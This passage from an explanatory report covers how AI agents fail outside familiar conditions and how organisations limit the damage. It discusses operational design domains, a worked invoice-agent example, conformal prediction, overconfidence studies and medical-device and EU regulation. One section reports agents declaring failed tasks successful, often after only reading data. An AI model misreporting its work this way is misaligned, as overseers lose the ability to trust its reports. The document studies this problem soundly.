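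Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and another harness might give different results. They also did not test any of the models that brought the largest gains on the Remote Labor Index, so their results don't show whether Fable 5.2 is more consistent as well as more capable.

### Separating distribution shift from other causes

Distribution shift is only one possible reason a deployed system might fail. The table lists several causes, each with a comparison that would isolate it.

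| Possible cause | Example | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | A sepsis model meets sicker patients | Same model, definition and record-keeping, different patients |
| A different measure of success | Billing codes or clinical criteria for sepsis | Same model and patients, different definition |
| Bad or oddly worded instructions | A reworded customer request | Same task and settings, different wording |
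| Missing access | No Photoshop, or only one hour to work | Same model and project, with the software or time added |
| A poor interface | An agent has to work through screenshots and clicks | Same model and project, with text commands instead |
| Overloaded human support | Waymo's backlog of requests | Same cars and streets, more people to answer |

Researchers have made some of these comparisons. Dutta and colleagues changed the definition of sepsis, and Rabanser and colleagues changed the wording of requests. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two interfaces. It completed 1.7% of the freelance projects using text commands and 0.8% using a graphical desktop, but the difference is about two projects, too few to support a firm conclusion.

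Errors in a benchmark can make agents look worse than they are. Researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When a separate group, Rabanser and colleagues, removed those tasks, accuracy rose and the agents seemed less overconfident, because the benchmark no longer marked confident, correct answers as wrong.

Observational studies can rarely make such clean comparisons, because several things differ at once. Two hospitals differ in their patients, the speed of their laboratories, and when their doctors order tests. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had retrained the model, so the study can't show how much retraining helped.

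A deployed system can also change the data used to judge it. In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert could be counted as correct partly because it had prompted a doctor to do both. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from doctors, but this meant they couldn't test whether alerts help patients. Neither study was designed to measure whether the model saves lives.

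Closed training data make general agents' failures harder to explain. When an agent fails to transcribe a piece of music, for example, outsiders can't tell whether such work was rare in its training data, whether it couldn't process the audio properly, or whether it never checked the result.

Waymo's update will also be hard to evaluate. If the cars cope well in the next large power cut, the new software may be the reason, but so may a shorter outage, emptier streets or more support staff.

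## Ways to make agents dependable outside their training domain

An organisation can limit the damage from an agent's failures on unfamiliar work even if it can't tell why they happen. It can restrict the agent to tested conditions, pass doubtful cases to a person, or change the system to handle more of those cases. Each method depends on assumptions that may not hold for unfamiliar work.

### Stating where an agent should work

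An automated car's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to work in, covers the environment, geography, time of day and road features, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). A car designed for dry motorways in daylight should not drive on a city street in snow, and it can usually detect when it is about to leave its domain by using its map and sensors. Even with a defined domain, nobody can list every driving situation, so engineers try to choose test cases that cover all the essential ones.

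In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed writing such domains for AI systems in general. Instead of roads and weather, they would specify the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise (such as training data or an interface), legally protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. Khlaaf notes that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, never a "generic" vehicle, and argues that a general-purpose model likewise needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf illustrated the scheme with three sample hazards but did not test whether it prevents failures.

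A domain for a general agent is harder to define because nobody has a list of the variables. Road engineers can measure rainfall and speed, but there is no similar list for everything a user might type, and Rabanser and colleagues found that merely rewording a request could make an agent fail. Tools add to the difficulty because an agent that can browse the web and run code can affect almost anything connected to its computer. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts such agents with domain-specific ones, such as an airline assistant that can look up tickets and issue refunds but has no internet access. Restricting an agent's tools defines much of its domain.

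A domain also has to cover what an agent is allowed to do. *Position* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is able to drive down a crowded hospital corridor but must not do so at certain hours. It also calls for a planned response that brings the agent to a safe state or hands control to a person when the agent leaves its domain. The safe state depends on the job. An agent that pays invoices can usually stop until morning without causing problems, but Waymo's cars blocked traffic when they stopped and waited.

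### A domain for an invoice agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to process invoices from its suppliers. A first draft of the domain might look like this.

| Part of the domain | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Typed PDF invoices of up to 20 pages, in English or German and in euros, from suppliers already in the company's records |
| Tools | Read the invoice mailbox, supplier list and purchase orders; schedule payments in the accounting system; no web access or running of code |
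| Permissions | May match an invoice to an order, assign an expense category and schedule payment; may not add suppliers, change bank details or write to anyone outside the company |
| Spending limits | €2,000 per invoice and €10,000 per day |
| Handing over to a person | No matching order, a difference of more than 2% from the order, new bank details, a repeated invoice number, more than one plausible category, or two failed tool calls in a row |
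| Safe state | No payment; the invoice goes into a person's queue with the reason |

The harness should enforce as much of this as possible with ordinary code. An accounting system that rejects payments over €2,000 enforces the limit whatever the model does, while a limit stated only in the prompt depends on the model following it. The daily limit is especially useful because it caps losses from scheduled payments at €10,000 a day without anyone having to predict how the agent will fail.

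Some of the conditions still depend on how the model reads the document. If the model misreads a €19,000 invoice as €1,900, the payment passes the limit check and the supplier gets too little. The comparison with the purchase order would catch this error unless the model also picked the wrong order.

The company must also have enough people to handle the cases the agent hands over. With 1,000 invoices a day, an 8% handover rate and five minutes per case, this takes nearly seven hours of work a day. If a large supplier changes its invoice layout and the rate rises to 30%, it takes 25 hours. The company will then be under the most pressure to loosen the conditions for handing over cases, even though that is when it needs them most.

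### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector for unfamiliar inputs tries to estimate whether an invoice is like the ones already tested, because no code in the harness can check this directly. It scores how unusual each input is, for example by measuring how far the model's internal representation of it lies from those of known examples, and flags inputs whose score exceeds a threshold.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in several settings no method can get as close as desired to the best possible detector, however many examples it learns from. The invoice agent illustrates one reason. Suppose all past invoices are in euros. Later invoices in dollars might come from a new subsidiary with different tax rules, in which case the agent should hand them over, or from old suppliers, in which case they need no special treatment. The past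 invoices are the same in both cases, so a detector trained on them will treat the dollar invoices the same way in both and be wrong in one. More training examples also don't help when familiar and unfamiliar inputs look identical, as with a perfect forgery.

Fang and colleagues also note that some of the conditions for their impossibility results may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) use a weaker standard for learnability, which lets the number of examples needed vary by problem instead of requiring one number that is enough for every problem of a given type. Several negative results then become positive, and they provide algorithms for those cases. A company would still have to work out how many examples its own problem needs.

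Even a good detector produces many false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of invoices are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 invoices, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and 495 familiar ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are right.

A company whose agent runs on a closed model doesn't know what was in the model's training data, so it can compare new inputs only with the cases it has tested. An unfamiliar input may also be harmless, as the longer puzzles were for Ran-Milo and colleagues' model, while an ordinary-looking one can still cause a failure. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor substitute for directly estimating whether the answer is right.

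### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about errors without assuming anything about how the model works. It needs calibration cases that have known answers and were not used in training, and a score for how badly each possible answer fits.

For the invoice agent, take 99 invoices whose expense category an accountant has confirmed. The score of a category is 1 minus the probability the model gives it, so a confident correct answer has a low score. With $n$ cases and an error target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$th smallest score of the correct categories, where

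$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a 10% error target, $k = 100\times0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose this score is 0.8. For each new invoice, the agent keeps every category with a score of at most 0.8, which means a probability of at least 20%.

Suppose the agent keeps every category to which the model gives at least 20%. If the model gives "travel" 95%, only that category remains and the agent can proceed. If it gives "travel" 45% and "training" 35%, both remain and a person decides. If no category reaches 20%, none remain, which is also a reason to ask a person.

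The set contains the right category at least 90% of the time if the new invoice and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. The new invoice's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it doesn't exceed the threshold.

Stricter targets need more cases. With a target of 1%, the threshold is the largest of the 99 scores. With a target of 0.5%, $k$ is 100, but there are only 99 scores, so there is no threshold and the agent would have to keep every category.

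The guarantee is an average over all invoices, so a company could easily overestimate how reliable the agent is on some of them. If 5% of invoices are for building work, the sets could miss the right category for all of these and still reach 90% overall by containing it for 94.7% of the others. The errors may also be concentrated among the invoices the agent handles alone. If 60% of invoices get a single category and all the errors fall in that group, about 17% of the agent's unsupervised decisions are wrong.

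The guarantee also does not hold when new cases are not exchangeable with the old. Suppose the company buys a construction firm, and the correct category scores above 0.8 for 40% of that firm's invoices. The sets then contain the right answer only 60% of the time, and the procedure does not reveal this. The company could recalibrate with 99 labelled invoices from the new firm. Needing labels from the new domain is also a drawback of the domain adaptation bound, because its most important assumption can't be checked without them. *Position* treats guarantees under such drift as an open problem and suggests that more robust conformal methods may help.

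An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so the steps within a run are not exchangeable either. Applying the method to whole runs, with one score for each run, is safer, but it requires many completed runs whose outcomes someone has checked.

### Whether agents know when they will fail

Agents could hand over doubtful cases more easily if they could estimate their own chances of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

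*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes across several files of real software. One copy of a model wrote the change, and other copies estimated the chance that it was correct, some before the work began and others after reading the finished change. The AUC here measures how well the estimates separated successes from failures, and guessing would score 0.5.

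| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUC before | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too optimistic, and reading the finished work did not help them tell success from failure. It may have made them worse at it, but the differences are too small to be statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one case, a model gave itself a 45% chance of success beforehand because it would need the exact name of a Chromium browser setting. After reading the finished code, it estimated 82%, but the code failed.

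Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, lowered the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

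Part of the improvement came from lower estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, bug-hunting lowered the estimates about equally for good and bad work. A standard statistical correction to the ordinary estimates brought them much closer to the actual success rates than bug-hunting did. But estimates that are accurate on average may still not show which work to check. The correction also has to be fitted to known outcomes, so it may fail on a new kind of task.

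An overconfident agent makes bad decisions even if it reasons correctly from its estimates. Barkan and colleagues found that models do roughly reason this way. Suppose a task earns €100 if it succeeds and costs €100 if it fails. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 73% expects to gain €46, so it accepts. If its true chance is 35%, it loses €30 on average. After failures in the same session, some models lowered their estimates and made much better decisions, but others did not.

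These models are several generations old as of late 2026, and current models probably have different levels of confidence. But in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, newer models were not always better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

### Predictors that only recognise hard tasks

Other researchers train a separate program to watch an agent's run and predict failure. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) explains that such a program can score well just by identifying which tasks are hard. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task ten times each, failing once on the easy task and nine times on the hard one. A predictor that rates every run of the hard task high-risk and every run of the easy task low-risk has an AUC of 0.90, yet it can't distinguish failed runs from successful runs of the same task. It could help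 a company decide which tasks to give the agent, but not when to interrupt a run.

The length of a run can also make a model seem able to predict failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that failed attempts tend to differ in length from successful ones, so a model can score well just by counting steps. In its tests on 64 simulated household tasks, a small model's confidence had an AUC of 0.784 over all steps, but before the first step it was exactly 50% every time.

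Agents also report success when they have failed. In tests on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that among agents that explicitly signalled completion, 75.8% of failures were reported as successes. Often the agent had read data without changing anything, then declared the task finished. Language models used as judges detected these cases little better than chance (AUC of at most 0.54), partly because they treated long, complex runs as a sign of success. Much simpler statistical classifiers detected them reliably within each benchmark, but they need labelled failures to train on, which a company entering a new domain won't have.

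Checking the outcome directly avoids much of the problem. After the invoice agent reports a payment, the harness can look for that payment in the accounting system and compare its amount and account number with the order. This works only when success leaves a trace that a program can check.

### Asking instead of guessing

Some agents guess at missing information when they should ask for it. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 recorded runs and found that models sometimes replaced a missing item with a plausible alternative. For example, an invoice agent might match an invoice without an order number to the most similar order. van Duijn and colleagues recommend that agents in high-stakes work ask for clarification or abstain when uncertain. This is sensible, but the evidence on overconfidence suggests that a company shouldn't rely on the model to decide when to do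 so. A rule in the harness that stops any payment without an order number works even if the model is confident in its guess.

Abstaining improves accuracy on the remaining cases only if the agent is more likely to abstain on cases it would get wrong. Suppose an agent would get 10% of invoices wrong, and it hands 20% of all invoices to a person. If it picks those at random, it still gets 10% of the rest wrong. If the invoices it hands over include half of the errors, the error rate on the rest falls to 6.25%. The company pays for the same amount of human work in both cases.

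### Repairing the system

Once people find a weakness in an agent, they can give it more information or change its weights. The right choice depends on whether the agent lacks a fact or an ability.

| Repair | Suitable case for the invoice agent | What it assumes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from documents | A new tax rate | Someone has written the fact down, and the search finds it | The model ignores or misapplies the document |
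| Added memory | One supplier puts the total on the first page | A lesson from one run fits later ones | Old or wrong notes keep influencing payments |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Handwritten invoices that the model often misreads | Enough correct examples, similar to future cases | Loss of earlier abilities |
| Continual updating of weights | Invoice formats that change every week | A steady supply of reliable feedback | Gradual decline that nobody notices |

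Retrieval and memory are the easiest methods to reverse, because a person can read and delete an entry. But they can't supply a missing ability, such as applying unfamiliar documents, an ability Dou and colleagues found to be patchy.

Fine-tuning can add an ability, sometimes with very few examples, as in the letter-string experiments. But it risks catastrophic forgetting, because the same weights serve many tasks. Training on handwritten invoices adjusts those weights to read handwriting better without preserving the model's other abilities.

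Fine-tuning an agent on rare inputs can lower its overall accuracy if it gets even slightly worse at common ones. Suppose an agent handles 95% of typed invoices correctly but only 60% of handwritten ones, which make up a tenth of the total. Overall, it gets 91.5% right. Fine-tuning raises its accuracy on handwritten invoices to 90% but lowers its accuracy on typed ones to 90%, so its overall accuracy falls to 90%. With these changes, overall accuracy would rise only if handwritten invoices made up more than a seventh of the total.

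Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, or by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. They can switch the added weights off for other work. With either method, they still need to retest old tasks, and a company using a closed model can retest only the abilities it has thought of.

Continual updating repeats this risk with every update. It also depends heavily on good feedback. If busy staff approve payments without reading them, the agent learns from its own mistakes as though they were correct. Most organisations would therefore do better to collect new cases continuously but release new weights in tested versions.

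Any of these repairs can invalidate earlier safeguards. After fine-tuning, the model gives different probabilities, so the conformal threshold of 0.8 guarantees nothing until the company recalculates the scores. The same is true if the supplier updates the model without telling anyone.

### Planned changes to medical devices

Regulators face the same problem when a product they have approved keeps changing. The rules for this are most developed for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally review a significant change to a device before the manufacturer releases it. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that manufacturers therefore generally lock their models after release. It adds that the FDA's adverse-event database can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because it is not a reportable event.

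A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get future changes approved in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should list the intended changes, give the methods and pass marks for testing each one, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can include updates that software makes automatically, but the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A change outside the plan, or one that doesn't follow the agreed methods, will probably need a new application. The current version of the guidance (2025) keeps all three parts of the plan.

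*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers used such a plan to update Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. They retrained the model and tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. They also compared the two versions in subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was no worse. This guards against the hidden losses that fine-tuning can cause.

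Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify the barriers to wider use.

Plans of this kind suit a model with one task and a known measure of success. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes them as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning", for new uses or for unrestricted replacement of the model. They suit general models less well, and in August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including agents.

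That discussion paper, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplies the model inside it. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to that company's updates, and whether stronger monitoring after release could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the agency will readily accept this trade. Lenz notes that existing rules require new tests when a design changes, but generative AI may drift without any distinct change. By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington expects that formal policy could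 take months or years.

### Adaptive systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which covers far more than medicine, defines an AI system as one that may show "adaptiveness after deployment", so a system can fall under the Act whether or not it keeps learning. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lifetime, and their instructions must state their level of accuracy. Developers of those that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. An invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that screens job applicants would.

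The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that affects its compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment. Changes that the provider defined and documented in advance are exempt, much as under an FDA plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. "We will retrain the model each month" might be too vague, while a list of every new data source might be impossible to write.

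In 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says one reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. By then the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly provides more time and leaves excessive demands in place.

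A proposed reform of the EU's separate law on medical devices would also add change control plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that the cost of reassessment now leads many manufacturers to sell devices with static models. It also warns that a plan helps only with changes the manufacturer can foresee, which is often impossible for innovative systems. This is especially difficult for agents, which adapt mostly through their context and stored notes. An agent in a hospital could save a note about an unfamiliar scanner and then handle the next patient's images differently. Its weights would not have changed, and no one could have covered that scanner in the plan.
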